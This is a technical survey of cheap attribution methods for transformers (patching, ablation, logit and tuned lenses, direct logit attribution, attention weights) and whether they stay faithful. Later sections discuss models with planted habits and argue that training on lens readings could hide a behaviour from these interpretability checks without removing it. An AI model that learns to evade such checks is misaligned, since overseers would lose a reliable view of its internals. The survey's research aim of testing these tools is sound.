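# Cheap Attribution Methods and Whether They Stay Faithful Under Training

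## Attribution, faithfulness and the causal tests used as the yardstick

An attribution is a score for how much an input feature or internal component of a neural network contributed to a given output. For example, a language model might continue the text "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Attribution over the input scores each word, and presumably "Colosseum" should score high and "is" low. Attribution over the model's internals scores its components, and a few middle layers might account for most of the contribution to "Rome".

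*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) dates the growth of attribution methods to the period when neural networks became too large to read directly and people wanted to know why a model had made a particular decision. Mechanistic interpretability, which came later, studies how a network solves a whole class of problems, and it applies similar scores to internal components. Developers use attributions to check that a model relies on the features they intended. Some researchers have also trained models on the scores, which raises the question of whether a score still describes the model afterwards.

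Many attribution methods need only a few passes through the network. The slower alternative is to change one part of the network, run the rest, and measure how the output changes. Researchers use these interventions to grade the faster methods because they measure an effect instead of estimating it. However, they are a less reliable standard than this use suggests, since two reasonable ways of intervening on the same component can give quite different results.

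### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, its embedding. From there on the model keeps one running vector per token position. Researchers call this the residual stream, because each layer reads it and adds something back to it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write the update as

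z_l = z_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

where z_l is the stream after layer l, a_l is what the layer's attention adds and m_l is what its MLP adds.

An attention layer moves information between positions through several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes weights over the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted sum of what it reads there, and writes the result into the stream at the current position. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and maps the results back to the width of the stream. The intermediate numbers are the MLP's neurons.

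After the last layer, a normalisation step divides the stream by a measure of its size, and the unembedding matrix converts the result into one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The final stream is the sum of the embedding and one term for each head and each MLP. Several attribution methods that need little compute rely on little more than this sum.

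### Faithfulness, plausibility, and two kinds of effect

Faithfulness is how well an attribution predicts how the output changes when the scored part changes. Plausibility is how well it matches what people think should matter, whether or not the model uses it. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise a fish by the fingers of the angler holding it. For such a model, a faithful heat map highlights the fingers, even though people would find one that highlights the fish more plausible. Asking people to rate explanations therefore measures plausibility, even when the raters are careful.

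Faithfulness is a matter of degree. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) adopts the view that any interpretation is an approximation and will miss some of the underlying behaviour. The phrase "when the scored part changes" in the definition also doesn't specify what the part changes to, or whether the rest of the network is allowed to respond. Much of the disagreement between tests comes from those two gaps.

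A component's direct effect on a logit is what its output vector contributes through the residual stream and the unembedding alone, without passing through later components. Its total effect is the whole change in the model's output when the component changes, including the effect of later heads and MLPs whose outputs change because they take that vector as input.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives a component's direct effect on the correct next token as the dot product W · C, where C is the component's output vector and W is the unembedding direction for that token, with the normalisation included as a constant. One forward pass supplies C for every component. Measuring a total effect requires a new run that replaces C and recomputes everything downstream, followed by a comparison of the logits before and after the replacement.

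The two numbers can differ greatly. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". The head's own output does not directly raise that logit, so its direct effect is about zero, but the completion fails without it.

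### Activation patching

Activation patching measures a total effect by copying one activation from one run of a model into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) divides the procedure into three runs. In the clean run, the model processes a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in", and the experimenter stores the outputs of the components being studied. In the corrupted run, the model processes a closely matched prompt with a different answer, such as "The Louvre is in". In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the experimenter replaces one component's output with its stored value from the clean run and lets later layers compute as usual. If the output moves from "Paris" back towards "Rome", the component carried some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts.

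The usual measure is a logit difference, here the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris", and the score is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 in the patched run. The patch has recovered 3 of the 6 points between the two prompts, so the component scores 0.5. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. Scores can fall outside that range, for example when a component works against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda prefer logit differences to probabilities partly because probabilities can hide such components. The fraction can also be computed from a single logit, as *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) does with the logit of the clean answer, in experiments on whether a model picks a multiple-choice option before it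 attaches a letter to it.

The choice of corrupted prompt determines which components patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt locates the components that handle language, while patching from the Louvre prompt locates the components that handle the landmark. Patching misses components that respond the same way to both prompts. For example, if the prompts are "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", it will miss a component that only represents that the answer should be a country.

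The direction of patching also affects the result. Denoising, which copies clean activations into a corrupted run, tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a component C that reads from A and B. If C needs both inputs, denoising A alone doesn't restore the output, because B is still corrupted, but noising A alone breaks the circuit. If either input is enough, denoising A restores the output, but noising A has no effect because C can still use B. A sweep in one direction can therefore score a component at zero even though the model uses it.

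### Ablation, input erasure and their cost

Ablation removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros, mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset, and resample ablation replaces it with its value on another input. When that other input is a matched prompt, resample ablation is the same as noising. Miller and colleagues note that mean and resample ablation delete only what varies across the dataset and keep what is constant, which helps an experimenter isolate one narrow task while leaving general grammar intact.

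Input erasure applies the same idea to the words of the input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, use two standard scores. Sufficiency is the confidence the model loses in its original prediction when only the tokens ranked highest by the attribution are kept and the rest are replaced. Comprehensiveness is the confidence it loses when the highest-ranked tokens are removed. Low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness are good. If a classifier is 90% confident that a review is positive, 85% confident when only the top tenth of the tokens remain, and 30% confident when that tenth is missing, sufficiency is 5 points and comprehensiveness is 60 points. Hase and colleagues average each score over several fractions, from 5% of tokens to 50%.

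All of these tests take a lot of compute because each component needs its own pass. Even GPT-2 small, which is tiny by present standards, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, so a full sweep takes 156 patched passes per pair of prompts, or 78,000 passes over 500 pairs. Attribution patching estimates all the patches from a gradient. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass per pair, or 1,500 passes for the same 500 pairs, however many components there are. The gap is even larger if the experimenter scores connections between components, because the number of connections grows much faster than the number of components.

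### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Cheap scores are worth having only if they pick out the right components. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark partly to measure this on common terms. One of its two tracks concerns circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is supposed to account for its behaviour on a task. The method under test scores every connection (or every component), the benchmark assembles circuits from the top scorers, and it ablates everything outside the circuit with activations from a counterfactual input. The faithfulness of the circuit is

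f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

where m is a logit difference and "empty" is the model with everything ablated. This has the same form as the patching score, with many parts changed at once.

Mueller and colleagues compute f for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and summarise the resulting curve in two ways. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and 0 is best. The two measures disagree when a circuit outperforms the full model, which can happen if it leaves out components that work against the right answer. If f = 1.5 at some size, CPR is higher than it would be at f = 1, but CMD is worse because the curve is 0.5 above the line. CPR is therefore better for finding components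 that promote a behaviour, while CMD is better for finding a circuit that reproduces everything the model does on the task, including what hurts its performance.

The tasks are indirect object identification ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is "Mary"), two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The table gives plain means over the eleven combinations of model and task for which Mueller and colleagues report results for every method listed. Every listed method that needs a second input uses a counterfactual one.

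| Method | How it scores | Mean CMD (lower is better) | Mean CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | connections, gradients averaged at steps between the two inputs | 0.07 | 1.56 |
| EAP (edge attribution patching) | connections, one gradient | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| EAP-IG-activations | connections, gradients averaged at steps between two activations | 0.09 | 1.30 |
| NAP-IG | single neurons, averaged gradients | 0.32 | 0.89 |
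| NAP (node attribution patching) | single neurons, one gradient | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Information flow routes | connections, similarity between vectors written and read | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| Random | chance | 0.72 | 0.27 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG-inputs does best overall. Its lead over a single gradient is slight on CMD but large on CPR. Node-level methods are at a disadvantage because the benchmark measures size by counting each included node as all of its outgoing connections. Information flow routes, the only method here that involves neither a gradient nor an intervention, scores modestly above chance on average and below chance on some tasks.

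In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran RelP, a form of relevance propagation that needs one backward pass, on the benchmark's Llama 3.1 tasks. They describe RelP as the best-performing method, but its average CMD of 0.08 is the same as plain EAP's on those tasks, and EAP-IG-inputs scores 0.10. When scores are this close, the order of the top methods depends on which models and tasks are averaged.

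Mueller and colleagues could run exact edge-by-edge activation patching only on the smaller models, where, surprisingly, it was not reliably the best method. On indirect object identification, its CMD (lower is better) was the best for GPT-2 small, at 0.02 against 0.03 for EAP-IG-inputs, but poor for Qwen 2.5, at 0.49 against 0.02. They also trained a small model to contain a known circuit and measured how well each method's scores separated the true connections from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. EAP-IG-activations reached 0.81 and exact patching 0.28.

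Part of the explanation may be that the exact method was so slow that Mueller and colleagues gave it fewer examples. A deeper cause, they say, is that patching measures the effect of changing each connection alone, while the benchmark removes thousands together. If two connections back each other up, patching either one alone has little effect, but removing both does serious damage. An approximation of single patches shares this weakness, so it cannot be the full explanation. It does mean, however, that a good MIB score is different from close agreement with single patches, and a claim that a low-compute method is "faithful" should specify which of the two it has.

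### Where the causal tests go wrong

The first problem is the choice of replacement value. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They then varied the test on the best-known circuit, which Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification and reported as achieving 87% of the full model's logit difference. Ablating connections instead of whole components, at the token positions that the circuit specifies, best represents the original hypothesis, and it gave a median well over 100%. Resample ablation tended to give lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position lowered scores further. Averaging the percentages for each prompt gave much higher results than taking the percentage of the averages. Scores for single prompts varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands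 of percent.

Miller and colleagues argue that there is no single correct ablation procedure. They base this on a model whose true circuit is known because it was compiled from a short program. One connection in the model carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection is dispensable under resample ablation, which substitutes identical positions, but essential under zero ablation, which destroys them. Earlier work had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the ground truth and found that three automatic search methods failed to recover it fully. All three methods used or approximated resample ablation. When Miller and colleagues ran the searches at the level of connections and scored them against the resample-ablation circuit, all three recovered it perfectly.

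MIB's evaluation uses counterfactual ablation, and methods that search with counterfactual inputs do better on it than the same methods with mean values. Plain EAP, for example, scores a CMD of 0.03 on GPT-2 small with counterfactual inputs and 0.29 with means. Mueller and colleagues say they expected this.

A second problem is that an intervention can put the model in a state that never arose in training. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for patching reward models (which score answers for use in training), labels zero ablation as out of distribution by construction. Adding random noise to the embeddings has a similar problem. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swapping in a related name, on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL. Noise produced a clear peak of importance around layer 16, which earlier work had taken as a sign of where the model recalls facts, but the peak was barely visible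 with swapped names. In GPT-2 small, the two methods identified different attention heads for indirect object identification, and under noise one head that helps with the task appeared to hurt it. Zhang and Nanda offer tentative evidence that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms, and they recommend swapping names instead.

The same concern is easier to see with erased inputs. Hase and colleagues imagine a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words, and an attribution method that replaces the word with a mask token. Every score depends on the model's output for a lone mask token. Training never included that input, so the output comes largely from the random starting weights. Much of the attribution therefore reflects the initialisation, whereas people expect it to reflect what the model learned.

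The size of the effect depends on how the tokens are erased. Hase and colleagues removed the same random tokens in five different ways and tracked accuracy. For one classifier of film reviews, setting the embeddings to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than inserting mask tokens. Erasure scores are also easy to satisfy when the inputs are unfamiliar to the model. On a dataset of sentence pairs, trying random subsets of tokens and keeping the best one gave a sufficiency of −1.54 points, meaning that the model was slightly more confident with most of its input missing. Integrated gradients, a respected gradient method, scored a much worse 43.76 on the same models. When Hase and colleagues included masked inputs in training, the random search worsened to 15.38. Some of its earlier success had come from finding fragments that happened to push the model's confidence to an extreme,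 which is a risk for any method optimised against such a score.

The third problem is compensation, in which later layers make up for part of what an ablation removes. McGrath and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on factual prompts. For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect, even though ablation removes that direct effect and may also break later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 led attention layer 20 to contribute more to the correct answer. Some late MLPs that had been suppressing the answer also did so less once the ablation had weakened it. The model was trained without dropout, the practice of randomly switching off units during training, so dropout cannot explain the redundancy.

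Rushing and Nanda found the same thing for single heads, on ordinary training text and across several families of models. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Possibly 30% of the repair involves no later head or MLP. Removing a head tends to shrink the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. In one case this made zero ablation raise the correct logit, even though the head had been supporting it.

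How much this repair matters depends on how regular it is. Heimersheim and Nanda are not very concerned. They credit McGrath and colleagues with a figure of about 0.7 for the share of the original effect that backup components restore, which would leave 30% for an ablation to detect. But Rushing and Nanda found that repair varies between heads and between tokens for the same head, and sometimes exceeds the original effect, so their data do not support a constant correction. If an attribution method gives a head 0.5 and ablation gives it 0.2, the attribution method may therefore have measured the head's direct effect correctly, while the ablation measured what the model does without the head.

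### Remove and retrain

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed the remove-and-retrain test (ROAR) to address the problem of unfamiliar inputs. The experimenter computes attributions for every training and test example, replaces the top-scoring fraction of each input with an uninformative value, trains a new model from scratch on the altered data, and measures its accuracy. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the attribution method found the informative features. Because the new model was trained on inputs containing the replacement value, the drop is not caused by unfamiliar inputs.

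However, retraining means that ROAR tests a different model from the one being explained. Suppose a classifier of chest X-rays relies on a hospital's marker in the corner of the image, and an attribution correctly points to the marker. If the marker is removed and the model is retrained, the new model may learn to use the lungs instead and be nearly as accurate. ROAR would then give the attribution a low score even though it was correct. ROAR measures how much information about the label the removed features held that the remaining ones lack, which is a property of the dataset at least as much as of the classifier. Hase and colleagues add that ROAR evaluates attributions only in large batches, so it cannot assess the explanation of a single decision.

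Hase and colleagues also question the argument behind ROAR. Hooker and colleagues worried that after an erasure nobody can tell whether accuracy fell because information was lost or because the distribution shifted. Hase and colleagues reply that for one trained model there are no separate effects to distinguish, because the features changed and the prediction changed with them. If the erased input had been familiar, the model would have been a different one. They argue that the reason to avoid unfamiliar inputs is the mask-token problem, where the score reflects accidents of initialisation. That seems the better argument, and ROAR does not solve this problem for the original model, which still has not been trained on erased inputs.

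### Two places for a score in training

All the tests so far check whether a score describes a finished model. A developer who trains on the score changes that situation in one of two ways.

An attribution penalty makes the score part of the loss of the model in training:

loss(θ) = task loss(θ) + λ · distance(A_θ(x), target)

Here θ is the model's weights, A_θ(x) is its attributions on input x, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The target might be zero on the background of an image, or a map that people have drawn. Gradient descent can reduce the penalty by changing what the model relies on, as intended, but it can also find weights that give the same behaviour with different attributions. Faithfulness measured before training is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness afterwards, because it was measured on the old weights.

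A frozen scorer is a model whose weights stay fixed while its attributions or internal readings serve as a reward for training another model. If S_φ(y) is the scorer's reading of an output y, training adjusts the other model's weights to raise S_φ(y) and leaves φ unchanged. The scorer's mechanisms therefore stay as they were when tested, but training shifts the outputs it scores towards whatever earns a high reading. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results hold only for the distribution of prompts used to obtain them, so a developer who uses a frozen scorer needs to know whether its scores stay faithful on the outputs that training produces. A developer who uses a penalty has to repeat the causal tests on the new weights.

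## The logit lens and direct logit attribution

The attribution methods that need the least compute work directly on the residual stream and take only one forward pass. Apart from one normalisation, a model's logits are a linear function of its final residual stream. The logit lens therefore applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to an intermediate state of the stream, while direct logit attribution applies them to the output of a single component. Both give results in units of logits.

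### The logit lens

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in a post on the forum LessWrong. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) gives the formula as

logit lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_l))

where h_l is the stream after layer l at one token position, norm is the final normalisation and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The result is a probability for every token in the vocabulary, as if the model had stopped after layer l. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the example of a twelve-layer model that reads the sequence A B C A B. The right continuation, C, might enter the twenty likeliest tokens at layer 6 and only reach first place at the last layer.

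*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) lists several findings from this kind of decoding: predictions form gradually over the layers, multilingual models pass through an English-like stage before producing the target language, and false examples in a prompt derail the prediction only after a critical layer.

The lens relies on intermediate layers using the same coordinates as the last one, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* recounts that Belrose and colleagues found that hidden-state statistics differ more between layers that are further apart. They also found that lens readings are biased toward some tokens, are unreliable in early layers, and fail entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. If the lens shows nonsense at layer 4, the information may be missing or in a form that W_U can't decode.

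### Splitting a logit into parts

Direct logit attribution scores each component by its direct effect on a logit. In many current models, the final normalisation divides the stream by its root-mean-square size s and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. If u_t is the unembedding direction for token t with those weights included, and c runs over the vectors that sum to the final stream, the logit is

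logit_t = Σ_c (u_t · c) / s

and each term in the sum is one component's direct score. Researchers often subtract the scores for two tokens, such as "Rome" minus "Paris", because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The value of s depends on all the components together, but the usual approximation takes it from the actual run and treats it as a constant. The scores then add up exactly to that run's logit, but they only approximate the effect of removing a component, even if no later layer reacts, because removal also changes s. This change is the source of the self-repair that involves no later head or MLP. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) extends the idea of fixing s to a whole network. It holds the nonlinear terms fixed, including those in the attention softmax, which turns a modern language model into an equivalent linear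 system, but only for the input that supplied the fixed values.

The logit lens at layer l gives the running total of the direct logit attribution scores up to that layer, except that it divides by the size of the residual stream at layer l instead of its final size.

### When a later component cancels an earlier one

Suppose that head A adds 3 to the logit for "Rome", MLP B, several layers later, subtracts 3, and the rest of the model contributes 5. The logit is 5, and the direct scores of A and B are +3 and −3. The effect of removing A depends on why B subtracts 3. B may read A's vector from the stream and write its negative, or it may respond to something else in the prompt, independently of A. The table ignores normalisation.

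| Component | Direct score | Logit without it, if B responds to A | Logit without it, if B ignores A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | +3 | 5 | 2 |
| MLP B | −3 | 8 | 8 |

Suppose component A adds 3 to the logit for "Rome" and a later component B subtracts 3. If B is responding to A, removing A leaves the logit unchanged, because B then has nothing to cancel. If B subtracts 3 regardless of A, removing A lowers the logit by 3. Direct logit attribution gives the same scores in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. The logit lens can't distinguish them either. Its reading for "Rome" rises by 3 after A and falls by 3 after B, which might look as if the model had considered an answer and rejected it, even when A has no effect on the output.

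Real models contain something like the responsive B, as the late MLPs in the experiments of McGrath and colleagues showed.

### Lenses with a correction for each layer

Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens in 2023 to deal with the mismatch in coordinates. It adds a learned matrix A_l and a learned offset b_l for each layer:

tuned lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · (A_l h_l + b_l))

Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts only A_l and b_l to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the model's final prediction and the lens's prediction. Once trained, the lens takes about as much compute to apply as the plain lens.

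This objective rewards the translator for predicting the final output from anything in the stream that correlates with it, whether or not later layers use that information. For example, a model's stream might encode by layer 5 that a prompt is about France, while later layers retrieve the capital without using that information. The translator can still learn to map it to "Paris". The tuned lens then shows "Paris" at layer 5, before the model has computed it, even though erasing the information about France would leave the answer unchanged. Barez and colleagues point out that decodable information need not play any causal role, and that the learned translation can hide intermediate steps. They cite evidence that the tuned lens skips over intermediate computation more than the logit lens does.

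The plain lens has no trained parameters, so it can't learn such a shortcut. At the position where the model predicts the next token, any information the lens decodes also has a direct path to the output, although a later layer may cancel it. Information decoded at earlier positions has no such path and can affect the prediction only if attention carries it forward.

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tried a different correction in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Their Jacobian lens multiplies h_l by a matrix J_l before the usual final steps. J_l is the derivative of the final stream with respect to the stream at layer l, averaged over a thousand prompts and over the current and later positions. Setting J_l to the identity matrix gives the logit lens. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) stresses that the matrix comes from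 the model's own local behaviour rather than from fitting a decoding objective, which removes the tuned lens's training pressure to guess the output.

In the example above, the direct path from A contributes +1 to the derivative. If B cancels A in the same way on most prompts, the path through B contributes −1. The Jacobian lens would then score A's vector at about zero, matching the ablation. But an average over prompts can miss what a component does on one prompt, and a derivative describes small changes better than the removal of a whole component.

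A LessWrong post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, where the two differed by a single rank at the remaining layer. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the Jacobian lens, which averages over effects on all later tokens and wasn't designed to predict the next one.

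### Attribution against patching in reward models

The most direct comparison between direct attribution and causal tests comes from *reward-lens*, which Nadaf wrote for reward models. A reward model outputs one number instead of a logit for every token, so a single vector w replaces the unembedding matrix, and each component's score is the dot product of w with what the component writes. Nadaf used two open reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, which each have 32 layers with one attention block and one MLP block per layer, or 64 blocks in total. For each of three qualities, he took one pair of answers, one preferred and one dispreferred. For each pair, he ranked the 64 blocks by the size of their direct score and again by how much patching each one changed the model's output. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

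| Reward model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | +0.125 | +0.075 | −0.027 |

Three of the six correlations are statistically significant, and all three are negative. On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the highest direct scores: 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91, counting back from the final layer. The largest patching effects came from the first MLP (30.31), the second MLP (11.53) and the first attention block (6.09). The last three MLPs had almost no effect when patched.

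Early layers can have large total effects and small direct scores because most of their effect passes through later layers. Nadaf attributes the mismatch in late MLPs to redundancy, where parallel paths compensate when one changes. That can't explain the last MLP's mismatch, because only the final normalisation follows it. Its direct and total effects should be nearly equal if both methods measure the same change.

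The two methods probably measure different things. The direct score can include everything the MLP writes, even what it would write for either answer, whereas patching measures only what differs between the two. Direct attribution also uses only the last token, while patching swaps activations across the whole sequence, between two answers whose words may not line up. This may also explain the 30.31 change in reward from patching. Skywork's rewards for the preferred and dispreferred answers differ by only 6.4 on average across the helpfulness pairs, so a patch with such a large effect probably did more than transfer the difference between two answers. It may have put the model in a state that never occurred in training.

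There was also only one pair per quality, so the negative correlations are weak evidence that direct attribution is worse than chance. They are better evidence that a high direct score shouldn't replace a causal test. The substitution is tempting because attribution is much faster. On one A100 graphics processor, it took about 10 seconds per pair, while a full patching sweep took about 30 minutes.

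van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, also report a failure of direct logit attribution, in a transformer that writes equations to fit numerical data. However, they use the term for something else. They patch out one component at a time and record how much the logit changes, which is a total effect. To build a circuit, they start with every component patched and restore them in order of their scores. For the sine operator, the first 50 components brought no improvement, and a faithful circuit needed nearly all of them. Their own method, which searches over whole sets of components, found a working circuit of 57.

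This result provides little evidence about projecting vectors onto the unembedding, because the method that failed was assembling a circuit from scores taken one component at a time. But direct logit attribution could fail in the same way, since it also doesn't measure how components depend on each other.

### What the lens misses in images

The logit lens can miss much of what is interpretable in vision-language models. These models cut an image into patches, turn each patch into a vector called a visual token, and feed these to a language model along with the text. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of describing visual tokens in words across 15 models. Its own method, LatentLens, finds the most similar internal states in a store built from about three million image captions. GPT-5 judged whether any of the top five descriptions fitted the patch, and it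 agreed substantially with human annotators. On average, it judged 68% of visual tokens interpretable with LatentLens, 32% when they were compared with the model's input embeddings, and 24% with the logit lens. The tuned lens did no better than the logit lens.

The logit lens did worst in early layers, as expected, but it also made another kind of error. In an image of written text, one patch contained the word "couch". LatentLens labelled the patch "couch", while the logit lens gave "potato", a plausible next word. The logit lens shows which token the model would predict from a given state, so "potato" is a reasonable output, but it doesn't tell a researcher what the patch contains.

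Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study whether their descriptions affect the models' behaviour. A judge who compares a description with an image is rating plausibility. The gap between 68% and 24% therefore shows that the logit lens overlooks a lot of content, but it doesn't show that the models use the content LatentLens finds.

### The same behaviour with different readings

Whether a model's behaviour determines its lens readings matters to a developer who wants to train on them. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this on 61 small language models, each with one of three planted habits: stating false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training recipes. Some trained the model to imitate example answers, some used synthetic documents about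 the habit, and some used pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The recipes also differed in whether they mixed in unrelated data, and one introduced the habit during the model's normal preference training instead of afterwards. Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often.

They then ran each model and its predecessor on 10,000 ordinary chat exchanges and applied the logit lens to the difference between the two models' activations. A language model judge marked which of the top 100 tokens related to the habit, and the score was the total probability of those tokens. To estimate how much of a score was noise, they also used each habit's judge to score models trained for the other habits.

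Lens scores varied widely between recipes, and the ranking of the recipes differed between habits. Many scores fell below the noise floor. For the submarine habit, switching to synthetic training data lowered the scores even though the models mentioned submarines just as often. Reshuffling the data made little difference in the one habit tested, so chance is unlikely to explain the spread. Jacobian lens scores also varied between recipes.

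A low score here may be accurate, because the exchanges were general and a model with no reason to mention submarines may barely represent them. But nobody had trained these models to evade the lens. If ordinary choices of data and objective can change the readings this much without changing the behaviour, training on a loss that includes the readings could probably lower them without removing the behaviour.

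### Training on the lens

Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, put the lens directly into the loss. They start from the observation that lens maps of newer vision-language models are poor: the patches that show a cat often don't decode to "cat". Their logit lens loss takes the boxes that people have drawn around objects as the target. For an object word v, it is

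L_lens = average over patches in the box of −log p(v | h) + average over the other patches of −log(1 − p(v | h))

where p(v | h) is the lens's probability for v at that patch. The full loss is the usual next-token loss plus 0.5 times L_lens, and L_lens applies only to the last layer. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with 7 billion parameters. They report sharper maps, better scores on locating objects and on avoiding hallucinated ones, and no loss of accuracy in answering questions about images.

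Sharper maps are more plausible because the training target was boxes drawn by people. Whether they are also more faithful depends on the choice of layer. A follow-up by the same two researchers, *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (2026), notes that the visual tokens' final states never take part in next-token prediction. There is no later layer in which the text positions could read them. Replacing all of these states with zeros would leave the answer unchanged, before or after the training, so by the causal definition of faithfulness, the maps score parts that have no effect.

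The training may still help indirectly. To produce "cat" at the last layer, the model has to keep information about the cat at that position through the earlier layers, where the text positions can attend to it. The better hallucination scores are consistent with this, but they could also come from a general benefit of being shown where objects are. To help separate the two explanations, one could patch the same visual tokens at earlier layers and check whether the high-scoring ones affect the answer most.

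The follow-up also identifies two faults in the loss. First, softmax probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of "cat" can lower that of "kitten", although the February paper had said the loss does not suppress related concepts. Second, a visual token with an unusually long vector can score highly for a word unrelated to the image. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki replaced the lens with the cosine between the visual token and the word's unembedding direction, which ignores length. Without any training, thresholded cosine maps from Qwen2.5-VL overlapped with the correct object outlines by 66.2% on one standard test set, compared with 63.2% for the logit lens. Their new loss trains on a version of this angle, but again only at the last layer, so the objection about faithfulness still applies.

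A loss on intermediate layers would at least act on states that the model goes on to use. Early-exit training applies such a loss. It trains intermediate layers to predict the next token, so that the model can stop early when the token is easy. If the model stops at a layer, the lens reading there is the output, so it is accurate by construction. But when the model continues, the loss has only trained the layer to match the final answer. Later layers may still compute that answer in another way, or cancel what the earlier layer wrote and replace it. The lens would then match the output from an early layer onwards but reveal less than before about how the model produced it.

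## Attention weights, decomposition and relevance propagation

The logit lens and direct logit attribution are applied to one position at a time, but someone asking why a model wrote "Rome" usually wants to know which earlier words mattered. Attention weights are a natural candidate for explaining this, because attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. Every head already computes these weights, and at each position they are non-negative and sum to one, so they are easy to plot as a heat map over the text.

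A head at position i reads the vector

o_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

where α_ij is its weight on position j and v_j is the value vector that the head computes there. The weight is only half of each term. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.01 contributes a vector of length 0.009. A token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5, over fifty times as much, but the heat map would show the first token as nearly the whole explanation.

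### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain predictions in models that were standard before transformers. In these models, a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, produced a hidden state for each word. A single attention layer then averaged these states to make the prediction.

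Their first test compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, and leave-one-out, which deletes the word and records how much the prediction changes. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 0 for no agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Between attention and leave-one-out, τ was about 0.33 on sentences from film reviews, about 0.4 on diabetes medical records, and only 0.05 and 0.14 for the two classes of a newsgroup task. Gradients and leave-one-out agreed more with each other than attention did with either.

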